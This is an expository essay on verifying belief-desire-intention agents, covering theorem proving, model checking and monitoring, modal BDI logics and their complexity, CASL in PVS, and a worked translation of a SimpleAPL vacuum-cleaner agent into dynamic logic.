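# Theorem proving for the high-level reasoning of belief-desire-intention agents

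## Belief-desire-intention agents and three ways to verify them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions from an explicit record of its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its desires or goals (what it should bring about) and its intentions (what it is currently working on). Researchers have used BDI agents for the high-level decisions of search robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft, where a bad decision can be expensive or dangerous. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe verification as the process that establishes justified confidence in a system's safe and correct operation. One form of verification is theorem proving, which uses logical inference to prove that the program has the property its designers require.

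Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, take as an example a robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake. The robot gathers sensor readings from one area, and at some point it has to stop searching and leave. What would it mean to prove that it makes this decision correctly? The obvious requirement is that it never leaves anyone behind, but no proof about the program alone can deliver that, since a survivor may lie under rubble where the sensors detect nothing. Fisher and colleagues settle for a requirement on the decision itself:

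$$\Box\big(B\,\mathit{can\_leave} \Rightarrow (B\,\mathit{found} \lor B\,\mathit{area\_empty})\big)$$

The box means "at every moment from now on" and $B$ means "the agent believes". So whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Here "believes" means only that the formula is in the agent's belief base, the set of facts the program currently stores as true.

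### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

The vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave an engineering reason for keeping all three, using the example of air-traffic management. No single sensor reading covers the whole situation (an aircraft can report the wind only where it is), so the program has to store a picture of the world and update it. It also has several objectives that may not all be achievable together, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and maximizing runway use.

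The case for storing intentions is less obvious. A program that recomputes its best course of action after every change may still be computing when the next change comes, but one that always completes its plans will sometimes finish a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff compromise by storing the chosen course of action and reconsidering it only when something significant happens. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that orders the landings keeps to its sequence, even if the wind shifts, until it believes that all aircraft have landed or that the next one cannot make its slot.

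Unlike knowledge, beliefs can be false. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes them as a view of the environment that may be partial or inaccurate. It adds that desires may contradict one another, while the intentions an agent adopts must be consistent, and that most implementations do not compute plans while the agent runs. The agent takes them from a library that a programmer wrote beforehand, where each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body of steps to execute.

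A toy version of the search robot needs only three plans. All three have the same trigger, the goal `finish_area`.

| Plan | Condition on beliefs | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Search | neither `found` nor `area_empty` | scan the next cell; set the goal `finish_area` again |
| Call for help | `found` | send the position to a second robot that lifts rubble; add the belief `can_leave` |
| Move on | `area_empty` but not `found` | add the belief `can_leave` |

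The agent runs in a loop called the reasoning cycle. *Separating Agent-Functioning and Inter-Agent Coordination by Activated Modules* (2010) lists nine steps in a formal version of this loop, which the toy robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot has just scanned a cell, the camera has reported a person, and `found` is now in the belief base. The Search plan ended by setting `finish_area` again, so that goal is waiting as an event. The agent processes its incoming messages (there are none), selects an event (the goal), and collects the plans whose trigger matches (all three). It then checks their conditions against the belief base, and only Call for help passes. The agent selects that plan, adds its body to the intentions, selects an intention to work on, executes one step of it (sending the message to the lifting robot), and clears away any completed intention. The belief update is still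 waiting, and the agent handles it in the next cycle.

New sensor reports can arrive between the two steps, and they matter for the proof below.

Proofs about an agent require a formal account of this cycle. Rao (1996) observed that theorem proving and model checking were very complex in the expressive logics that researchers used to specify BDI agents, and that implemented systems treated beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data structures. His language AgentSpeak(L), the ancestor of most later BDI languages, came with an operational semantics, which is a set of rules that mathematically define the steps a program may take from each state. These rules make it possible to prove things about what the agent can do next.

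### The layers of an autonomous system

A BDI agent usually forms only the decision layer of a machine's software, the top layer, which chooses goals and plans. Below it, perception software turns camera images and other readings into statements such as "person detected", and planning software works out routes. At the bottom, control software continuously adjusts motors, wheels or thrusters. Papers divide these layers differently. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) puts the middleware that connects software to hardware in the middle layer. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) divides the top layer into decisions that follow rules and decisions that rest on principles, such as ethical ones.

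In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot flies the aircraft there. The agent has nothing more to decide until someone changes the destination or a fault occurs.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for making the decision-maker a separate program instead of training a single neural network or building one large control system to do everything. First, the reasons for a single system's actions are often opaque, and people want to know why autonomous software chose an action as well as what it did. Second, the lower layers deal with continuous quantities, which have a huge and possibly infinite range of values, but the agent rarely uses those values directly. Instead, a lower layer sends it a yes-or-no signal, such as an alert that fuel has fallen below a threshold. The agent then has a set of discrete choices, which formal methods handle much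 better than they handle aerodynamics.

Each layer can then have the analysis that suits it. Fisher and colleagues propose formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and physical testing for the hardware. The same thinking still guides designs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), for example, gives a BDI agent the executive decisions of a robot partly because engineers can verify them. The drawback of this separation is that every yes-or-no alert depends on an assumption about the software that produces it, and verifying the agent does not test that assumption.

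### Theorem proving, model checking and runtime monitoring

To verify an agent by theorem proving, the verifier uses a formal logic to define the agent, including its initial beliefs, its plans and the rules of its reasoning cycle, and to state the property to prove. An automatic prover then searches for a proof without human help. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, a person guides the proof and a small trusted kernel checks each step.

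In practice the two overlap a good deal. Isabelle's `sledgehammer` tool automates the search for proofs, and *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) uses it on a small storage buffer, where one of the conditions to prove needs some arithmetic. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a ready-made method that works out what must hold for a robot's state machine never to get stuck. Isabelle's automatic tools can typically prove this condition. Luckcuck and colleagues report a larger proof, that a ground robot does not collide with obstacles, in which the prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically and people had to supply the other 15%.

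For the toy robot, the proof of the leaving requirement is short enough to give here. Assume that the robot starts with no intentions and without the belief `can_leave`, that the sensors can add only `found` and `area_empty`, and that nothing ever removes those two beliefs. The standard technique is to look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The requirement alone does not quite work as an invariant, because the agent may have checked a plan's condition several cycles before it executes the step that adds `can_leave`. So the invariant needs a second clause:

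1. If the agent believes `can_leave`, it believes `found` or `area_empty`.
2. If the step "add `can_leave`" is waiting among the intentions, the agent believes `found` or `area_empty`.

Both clauses hold at the start because neither "if" condition is true. When the agent adopts Call for help or Move on, the plan's condition makes clause 2 true. When it executes the waiting step, clause 1 follows from clause 2. Sensor reports only add beliefs, so they cannot make either clause false, and the remaining steps of the cycle do not change the beliefs or the waiting step in a way that affects the clauses.

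The proof fails if we drop the assumption that beliefs persist. Suppose the robot sends its message, a second scan shows that the "person" was a warm radiator, and the perception software withdraws `found`. In the next cycle the agent still adds `can_leave`, although it has no grounds for it. The failure occurs at this step and reveals a real bug in the plan.

A successful proof covers every state that the definition allows, even if there are infinitely many, so the number of cells in the area does not matter here. However, the proof is about the definition, and it applies to the running program only as far as the two match. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the property may be false or the person may not have found the right invariant yet.

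A model checker takes a model of the system, or in some tools the program itself, and a property, usually written in temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"). It explores every reachable state and either reports that the property holds or gives a counterexample, a concrete execution that violates it, which is a great help in debugging. Fisher and colleagues checked the leaving requirement with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. At each location the robot either detects a survivor or does not, and the checker follows both branches. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will later run, and does so offline, so the checking does not slow the agent down.

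If the check succeeds, no execution of the model violates the property under the inputs the verifier allowed for. A large number of states makes this check difficult. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a domestic assistant robot for which checking each safety property took 10,000 megabytes of memory.

Runtime monitoring compares the events from a running system with a formal specification. On a mismatch, the monitor can write to a log, alert a person or trigger corrective behaviour. For the search robot, it would raise an alarm when `can_leave` entered the belief base without either of the other two beliefs. A clean record shows that the robot has not broken the rule so far, which is much weaker than a proof. But monitoring checks the real machine in its real surroundings, so it can catch cases where the designers' model was wrong.

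### Safety and liveness, beliefs and facts

The leaving requirement is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. Here the bad thing is an unsupported belief that the robot can leave, and a single occurrence in any run refutes the claim. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". No finite period of operation can refute this claim, because the robot might still get there later.

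Verifiers generally want both. A robot that sits still forever satisfies the leaving requirement, since it never believes that it can leave. To rule this out, one would prove that the toy robot eventually comes to believe `can_leave`, which requires the further assumption that the sensors eventually report a person or an empty area.

Both examples concern what the agent believes. The people in the building care about a property of the world, that no undiscovered survivor remains in the area when the robot leaves. To prove this from a claim about beliefs, the verifier has to add premises about the rest of the machine. Fisher and colleagues note that if the robot's sensors detect people accurately and its motors work, then the requirement on beliefs implies the stronger conclusion that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. Those premises need their own evidence, from testing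 or some other analysis.

Fisher and colleagues defend stopping at beliefs. Nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. They also compare the agent with a person: we regard people as acting safely if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. What one can verify is that the agent never knowingly chooses danger, which they write as

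$$B(\varphi \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{bad}) \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg I\varphi$$

where the diamond means "at some future moment" and $I$ means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends $\varphi$. This lets an investigator separate an accident that followed from a false belief from one that the program's own choice made foreseeable.

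The argument about modelling the world is convincing. The comparison with people is less so, because a robot's designers also chose its sensors and perception software, so they can hardly blame bad information on luck. A search robot whose camera wrongly reports every area as empty would pass the verification and leave people under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of an agent's beliefs needs separate analysis.

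Researchers have used proof less than the other two methods on the decision layer. Luckcuck and colleagues found 32 papers on model checking across robotics as a whole, but only three each on theorem proving and runtime monitoring. They suspect that researchers use proof less because its tools are harder to master.

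## Choosing a logic for beliefs, goals and intentions

In the proof about the toy search robot, "the robot believes `found`" meant only that `found` was in a stored set. This approach starts from an agent program, treats its beliefs and goals as data, and proves how the data change. The alternative is to describe a rational agent by axioms in a modal logic, which adds operators such as "the agent believes that" and "the agent intends that" to ordinary logic. Modal logics came first, and they can express things the toy program leaves open, such as when an agent may give up an intention. But proofs in them take a lot of work and are hard to connect to code.

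### Intention as a goal that lasts

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals over time. The central part of the definition is a set of conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes two kinds of agent in Cohen and Levesque's theory. A fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when some further condition holds. For instance, a search robot with a relativized commitment could stop searching once it believes that the rescue team has called off the search.

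The theory relies on possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways things could be. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. For Cohen and Levesque, a world is a single line of events, and the worlds that fit the agent's goals are a subset of those it considers possible. This stops the agent from adopting goals it believes are impossible. But anything true in all the worlds it considers possible is then also true in all the worlds that fit its goals, so an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow also has the sunrise as a goal.

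A related problem is that a logic may treat the expected side effects of an intended action as intended too. If someone intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, it should not follow that she intends to be in pain. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's logic can block this inference only if she stops believing at some future time that the treatment hurts.

### Worlds with branching futures

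Rao and Georgeff make intention a third basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and they replace the line of events with a tree that has one past and many futures. Suppose the search robot is in a doorway and can't tell whether anyone is in the next room. It has two belief worlds, one with a survivor and one without. Each world branches because the robot can scan the room or turn back. The different worlds therefore represent what the robot does not know, and the branches within a world represent what it can choose. Rao and Georgeff compare the worlds to the chance nodes of a decision tree and the branches to its decision nodes.

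Belief then has an exact definition. If $\mathcal{B}^w_t$ is the set of worlds that the agent considers possible in world $w$ at time $t$, then

$$w_t \models \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w'_t \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } w' \in \mathcal{B}^w_t$$

The agent believes $\varphi$ at a moment if $\varphi$ is true at that moment in every world it considers possible. GOAL and INTEND have the same definition, each with its own set of worlds. Two more operators deal with the branches. "Inevitable" means "on every future path" and "optional" means "on at least one".

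Every belief world must contain a goal world, formed by cutting away some of its branches, and every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. The robot in the doorway might keep, as a goal, only the branches on which it eventually searches the room, and then commit to those on which it starts from the left. As a result, if the agent has the goal that some path leads to $\varphi$, it also believes that some path leads to $\varphi$.

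The reverse is not required, so the agent may also have goal worlds that are not part of any belief world. In the dentist example, if the filling is painless in one of these worlds, then pain is not true in every goal world and so is not a goal. This solution is slightly odd because what the agent wants depends on a world it takes to be impossible, but it gives the right answer however firmly the agent believes the filling will hurt.

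A bigger idealisation is that the agent believes all logical truths, since these are true in every world, along with every consequence of its other beliefs. No real belief base has this property, which logicians call logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem but keep the standard semantics.

### Three kinds of commitment

So far nothing connects today's intentions with tomorrow's. Rao and Georgeff add that connection as an axiom, and different axioms give different kinds of agent. For a blindly committed agent the axiom is

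$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\big)$$

In words, if the agent intends that $\varphi$ will eventually be true whatever happens, then it will keep that intention, whatever happens, until it believes $\varphi$. The "until" ($\mathsf{U}$) is weak, so the agent may also keep the intention forever. The other two kinds of agent have the same axiom with a different condition after the "until".

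| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Condition after $\mathsf{U}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes $\varphi$ | $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$ |
| Single-minded | it believes $\varphi$, or no longer believes $\varphi$ possible | $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi)$ |
| Open-minded | it believes $\varphi$, or no longer has the possibility of $\varphi$ as a goal | $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi)$ |

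Let $\varphi$ be "the robot has searched the east wing". If the only corridor to the east wing collapses and the robot notices, a single-minded robot may stop intending $\varphi$. An open-minded robot may also stop intending $\varphi$ when the corridor is intact but $\varphi$ is no longer one of its goals.

The axioms rule out the situation in which one would expect the blind robot to keep trying to get through the rubble. An agent that intends $\varphi$ to come about on every path also intends it to come about on some path, and because the three sets of worlds fit together, it must believe that such a path exists. A blindly committed agent can therefore never discover that its intention is hopeless, so assuming these axioms for a real robot means assuming that it will never find the corridor impassable.

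Rao and Georgeff prove from the axioms that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe $\varphi$. By the commitment axiom, the agent either comes to believe $\varphi$ or keeps the intention forever. Another axiom, which forbids endless procrastination, rules out the second case by requiring the agent to give up every intention eventually. For the other two kinds of agent, the theorem also requires that the agent keeps regarding $\varphi$ as possible, or keeps its possibility as a goal, until it believes $\varphi$.

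Rao and Georgeff point out a weakness in this result, although it looks like the liveness property a verifier would want. The proof never uses the axiom that an agent acts on its intentions, so the conclusion would also hold for an agent that does nothing intentional. They also note that an agent cannot control whether the extra premises hold. A more useful theorem later in the paper covers single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and do not lose the relevant beliefs while performing them. Rao and Georgeff consider this a reasonable expectation "in a world free of surprises", but collapsed buildings are not free of surprises.

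These conclusions are all about what the agent believes. To conclude that $\varphi$ actually comes about, Rao and Georgeff add the axiom $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \varphi$, which means that whatever the agent believes is true. For the search robot, this would mean assuming that its sensors are perfect and that its beliefs about the future are also true.

### What a proof costs

An automatic prover for such a logic has to decide whether a formula is true in all models. The usual method is to try to build a model in which the formula is false. *Taming the Complexity of Linear Time BDI Logics* (Bulling and Hindriks, 2011) uses a version of this method called a tableau.

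Here is a small example of how it works. Suppose the robot believes that it has found someone or the area is empty. Does it follow that it believes one of the two in particular? To find out, assume that it does not:

$$\mathrm{BEL}(\mathit{found} \lor \mathit{area\_empty}) \land \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathit{found}) \land \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathit{area\_empty})$$

Since the robot does not believe `found`, there is a belief world where `found` is false, and by the first part `area_empty` is true there. Since it does not believe `area_empty`, there is another belief world where `area_empty` is false and `found` is true. Neither world contains a contradiction, so the assumption is consistent and the conclusion does not follow. The toy robot's belief base could not represent this belief state, because it stores only individual facts.

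This example needed two extra worlds. In general, every "or" makes the prover try alternatives, every denied belief can require a new world, and every "until" makes the prover consider whether the awaited condition is true now or the wait continues at the next moment. Each choice multiplies the number of cases the prover may have to check. Bulling and Hindriks collect published results on how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a model.

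| Logic (all propositional) | Deciding whether a formula has a model |
|---|---|
| Beliefs of one agent | NP-complete |
| Beliefs of several agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear time (LTL) | PSPACE-complete |
| Branching time (CTL) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Beliefs, desires, intentions and linear time | in PSPACE |
| Agent dynamic logic | in 2EXPTIME |

Satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic is NP-complete, and modern solvers often handle it well in practice. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but every known algorithm for them can take exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems require exponential time in the worst case, and the bound for 2EXPTIME is doubly exponential. Rao and Georgeff's branching-time logic extends CTL*, which contains CTL, so its propositional part is at least as hard as the logics in the EXPTIME row. Propositional logics this hard can still be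 decidable, and *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) gives procedures for a family of them.

To reduce the complexity of reasoning, Bulling and Hindriks look for fragments, or restricted sets of simpler formulas, at the NP level. If the number of basic statements is unlimited, their candidate allows no temporal operator inside another and only limited nesting of beliefs, desires and intentions. The toy robot's leaving requirement fits, since it has a single "always" and no beliefs about beliefs. But proving it also requires describing the program, with formulas such as "always, if the robot executes this step, then at the next moment it believes `can_leave`". This formula has "next" inside "always", which is enough nesting to make linear temporal logic PSPACE-complete again.

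The worst-case results show that we should not expect automation alone to solve the general problem, but they do not settle the choice of logic. Bulling and Hindriks are mainly concerned with agents that reason about their teammates while working, whereas someone verifying an agent offline can wait longer for an answer. In a proof assistant, a person can also supply an idea that an automatic search would take exponentially long to find.

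First-order quantification makes automated reasoning considerably harder. It allows statements about all objects of some kind, such as "for every cell, if the robot has scanned it, then the robot believes it is clear". If the building has 200 cells, 200 propositional statements can replace this one. Without a fixed limit on the number of objects, no algorithm can decide whether every formula is valid. A prover may find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever on a formula that is not valid. When the logic also includes time as an infinite sequence of steps, no proof system can derive all the valid formulas.

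The original BDI logics were in this class. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic is first-order, and they do not address completeness. The lecture slides *Intentionality* call Cohen and Levesque's theory formally complex because it is first-order, quantifies over sequences of events, and makes some assumptions that have no counterpart in the semantics. The slides propose a propositional replacement with a complete proof system.

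### AgentSpeak(L) and the return to data

Rao blamed the complexity of these logics for the gap between BDI theory and implemented systems. D'Inverno and Luck, in *Formal Agent Development*, describe his two attempts to close it. At first he worked from the theory, with an abstract architecture that idealised an implemented system. With AgentSpeak(L) he went in the other direction: he took a system that already ran and wrote down its operational semantics. In a simplified form, the rule for adding a belief could look like this:

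$$\frac{\text{the next step of an intention is "add } b\text{"}}{\langle \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{I} \rangle \longrightarrow \langle \mathcal{B} \cup \{b\},\ \mathcal{I}' \rangle}$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is now the belief base, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of intentions, and $\mathcal{I}'$ is the same set without the step the agent has executed. If the condition above the bar holds, the agent may move from the state on the left of the arrow to the state on the right. To check whether the agent believes $b$, we look it up in the belief base. To prove a property of all runs, we check the rules one at a time, as in the toy robot's invariant proof, without having to consider other worlds.

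The drawback of this choice is that the logic no longer guarantees that an agent is rational in any respect. A programmer can write an agent that believes $b$ and not-$b$, or one that pursues an intention long after learning that it is hopeless. Single-minded commitment, which was an axiom in Rao and Georgeff's logic, becomes a property of the program that someone has to prove or disprove. This is an improvement for verification, because any theorem that depends on an axiom the real agent does not satisfy is worthless.

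### The Cognitive Agents Specification Language

A middle course keeps the possible worlds but uses an interactive prover for the proofs. *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2002) takes this approach. It presents CASL, a language for describing what agents know, want and do, and encodes it in PVS, a prover for typed higher-order logic.

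CASL is built on the situation calculus, a logic for describing change. A situation is a snapshot of the world, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation that results when an agent performs action $a$ in situation $s$. Each changeable fact has an axiom that defines how each action affects it. Knowledge is defined in the usual way, with situations as the possible worlds. An agent knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every situation that, as far as the agent can tell, might be the actual one. A goal concerns a whole course of events, so CASL evaluates it with respect to two situations, one for the present and one that determines how events turn out. For example, "become richer" means that total assets *then* exceed total assets *now*.

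The agents follow programs written in ConGolog, a language with loops, choices, concurrency and interrupts. In Shapiro and colleagues' main example, organizer agents try to arrange meetings, and each participant has a personal agent that accepts requests that do not conflict with earlier commitments. The personal agent's program refers directly to mental states. For example, one interrupt fires when the agent has the goal that its owner attend a meeting within the next fifteen minutes and knows that the owner is unaware of this goal.

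Shapiro and colleagues explain in detail the theorem that every bounded-loop program terminates. Such a program may go through a finite list but contains no while-loops or open-ended repetition. They assign each program a length. The empty program has length 0, and a single action or test has length 1. The length of a sequence is the sum of its parts, the length of a choice is that of its longer option, and the length of a for-loop is the number of items in the list times the length of the body. They then prove that every step leaves a shorter program, and since lengths cannot fall below 0, every run must end. When the program is a single test, for instance, passing it leaves the empty program, and PVS only has to confirm that 0 is less than 1.

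One difficulty with the encoding is that PVS would accept a program that picks any natural number $n$ and then performs an action $n$ times. Such a program contains no loop, but nobody can say in advance how long it is. Shapiro and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring that all possible results of a choice have the same structure.

The theorem covers the organizers but not the personal agents, which wait for requests indefinitely. Shapiro and colleagues argue informally that the whole system should stop, because each personal agent makes only a finite response to each request. They left the formal proof to future work. (The system as they first write it down does not stop in any case, because its clock can tick forever.)

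This result is weaker evidence than it looks that one can prove things about beliefs and goals, because whether a program has bounded loops depends only on its structure, and the proof does not use the axioms for knowledge and goals. A BDI agent's reasoning cycle is an unbounded loop, so the theorem could apply at most to the bodies of the agent's plans. Shapiro went further in his later thesis, *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, where he specified three multiagent systems, proved some of their properties and added a framework for verifying programs part by part.

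None of this work was applied to agent programs that people ran. Working versions of ConGolog existed, but Shapiro and colleagues were mainly interested in it as a specification language. A theorem proved in PVS therefore applied only to the specification, and a programmer who wrote the meeting scheduler in an agent language would have had to show separately that the code matched the specification.

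Almost two decades later, Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen (2021) wrote in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet looked into the viability of theorem proving for such agents. Taken literally, this is wrong. Shapiro and colleagues list "proof assistants" among their keywords, and they guided PVS through their proofs by typing commands for induction and simplification. Unlike Isabelle/HOL, PVS has no small kernel that rechecks the work of its decision procedures, but it is a proof assistant in the ordinary sense.

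Jensen and colleagues cite the CASL paper but object that it deals mostly with specifications and does not connect well with agent programming. That objection is fair, and it supports a narrower claim about practical use. Their work starts from GOAL, an agent programming language that already had a formal semantics, and they argue that verifying GOAL programs does not require logics as complex as the original BDI ones.

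## Translating a small agent program for an automatic prover

Jensen and colleagues' claim is also hard to reconcile with a 2010 attempt that was much closer to agent programming than CASL was. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, which extends the conference paper *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), Alechina, Dastani and colleagues translate a BDI agent's program into a formula and pass it to an automatic prover. They objected that a person had to guide the proofs in Shapiro and colleagues' work with PVS, and to avoid this they left out much of the agent language.

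### SimpleAPL

SimpleAPL is a fragment of the agent programming languages 3APL and 2APL. An agent's beliefs are a set of atoms such as `room1`, and its goals are a set of atoms or negated atoms. Any atom missing from the belief base counts as false (the closed-world assumption). The agent can't have a goal it believes it has already achieved.

The example agent is a vacuum cleaner that has to clean two rooms. It starts in room 1 with a charged battery and has the goals `clean1` and `clean2`. Cleaning one room uses up the whole battery.

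| Action | Precondition | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `moveR` | `room1` | `room2` | `room1` |
| `moveL` | `room2` | `room1` | `room2` |
| `suck` | `room1` and `battery` | `clean1` | `battery` |
| `suck` | `room2` and `battery` | `clean2` | `battery` |
| `charge` | not `battery` | `battery` | nothing |

An action may have several preconditions, as `suck` does, but no two of them can hold at once, so its effect is never in doubt. If $\sigma$ is the belief base and the action adds the atoms in $\mathrm{post}^+$ and removes those in $\mathrm{post}^-$, the new belief base is

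$$\sigma' = (\sigma \cup \mathrm{post}^{+}) \setminus \mathrm{post}^{-}$$

The agent then drops every goal it now believes it has achieved. (Alechina and colleagues' printed formula has the brackets in the wrong place, so it would never remove a belief. The text around it makes the intention clear, and a later talk, *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012), has the brackets as above.)

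Plans combine actions using sequence, if-then-else and while-loops. A plan can also test the agent's beliefs or goals, and it cannot continue past a test that fails. The agent gets its plans from planning rules, each with an optional goal, a condition on beliefs and a plan.

| Goal | Condition on beliefs | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| `clean1` | `battery` | if `room1` then `suck`, else `moveL` and `suck` |
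| `clean2` | `battery` | if `room2` then `suck`, else `moveR` and `suck` |
| none | not `battery` | if `room2` then `charge`, else `moveR` and `charge` |

The full languages allow variables and logical rules in the belief base, and they allow a single goal to be a conjunction. SimpleAPL allows none of these, so the vacuum cleaner cannot have the goal that both rooms are clean at the same time. It can only have two separate goals, which it drops one by one. SimpleAPL also omits messages between agents, abstract plans (which work like procedures), and the rules for revising plans and goals and for processing events.

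For an autonomous machine, SimpleAPL's most serious omission is events, because without them only the agent's own actions can change its beliefs. The toy search robot added `can_leave` without grounds because a sensor report arrived in the middle of a plan, and that bug cannot occur in SimpleAPL. Alechina and colleagues also assume that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed, although they note that adding the state of the environment to the model could relax these assumptions.

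### Propositional dynamic logic

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) is a modal logic in which the operators contain programs. For a program $\rho$ and a formula $\varphi$,

- $[\rho]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\rho$;
- $\langle\rho\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after some run of $\rho$.

Formulas about a program cover only runs that reach its end. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in room 1, and write $B$ for "the agent believes". Then $[\mathtt{moveR}]\,B\,\mathtt{room2}$ and $\langle\mathtt{moveR}\rangle\,B\,\mathtt{room2}$ are both true. If the agent is in room 2 instead, it cannot execute `moveR`, so there are no such runs. The first formula is still true because no run violates it, but the second is false.

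PDL builds larger programs from actions with four operations.

| Program | A run of it |
|---|---|
| $\rho_1;\rho_2$ | a run of $\rho_1$ followed by a run of $\rho_2$ |
| $\rho_1 \cup \rho_2$ | a run of either one |
| $\varphi?$ | does nothing if $\varphi$ is true; there is no run if it is false |
| $\rho^*$ | zero or more runs of $\rho$, one after another |

Mathematically, a program is a set of pairs of states, each pairing a state in which the program can start with one in which it can then end. Tests, sequence, union and repetition are enough to express the plans of SimpleAPL. "If $\varphi$ then $\pi_1$ else $\pi_2$" becomes $(\varphi?;\pi_1) \cup (\neg\varphi?;\pi_2)$. Only one of the two tests can succeed in a given state, so the union never allows a choice between the two plans. "While $\varphi$ do $\pi$" becomes $(\varphi?;\pi)^*;\neg\varphi?$, which repeats $\pi$ as long as $\varphi$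 is true and can end only when $\varphi$ is false.

Alechina and colleagues add the operators $B$ for beliefs and $G$ for goals. Unlike the operators in Rao and Georgeff's logic, these apply only to single atoms (or, for $G$, negated atoms) and involve no possible worlds. $B\,\mathtt{clean1}$ is true exactly when `clean1` is in the belief base, so logical omniscience does not arise.

### Turning the agent into one expression

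At the start both cleaning rules apply, so the rules alone do not determine what the agent does. The agent also needs an execution strategy, which determines when it may adopt a plan and which plan it works on next. Under non-interleaved execution, the agent picks any applicable rule, runs its plan to the end, and then picks again.

This strategy is easy to express in PDL. Each rule becomes a test of its conditions followed by its plan, and a union joins the rules. With $r_i$ for "in room $i$", $c_i$ for "room $i$ is clean", $b$ for a charged battery, and $s$, $l$, $r$ and $c$ for the actions `suck`, `moveL`, `moveR` and `charge`, one round of the vacuum cleaner is

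$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{vac} ={}& (Gc_1 \land Bb)?;\big((Br_1?;s) \cup (\neg Br_1?;l;s)\big)\\
&\cup\ (Gc_2 \land Bb)?;\big((Br_2?;s) \cup (\neg Br_2?;r;s)\big)\\
&\cup\ \neg Bb?;\big((Br_2?;c) \cup (\neg Br_2?;r;c)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The whole agent is $\mathit{vac}^+$, meaning one or more rounds.

A proof about this expression applies to the agent only if the two behave alike. Alechina and colleagues prove this equivalence by induction on the number of rounds. They show that, under its operational semantics, the agent can reach given beliefs and goals with no plan in progress if and only if some run of the expression ends with the same beliefs and goals.

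These formulas only describe states with no plan in progress, which limits what they can express. For example, the claim that room 2 is already clean whenever the vacuum cleaner is there with an empty battery holds after every completed round. But if the agent cleans room 1 first, its next plan is to move right and charge, and between those two actions it is in a dirty room 2 with an empty battery. A formula of the form $[\mathit{vac}^+]\varphi$ doesn't cover this intermediate state. Alechina and colleagues call such a formula a safety property, but it is weaker than a safety property in the usual sense, which has to hold at every moment.

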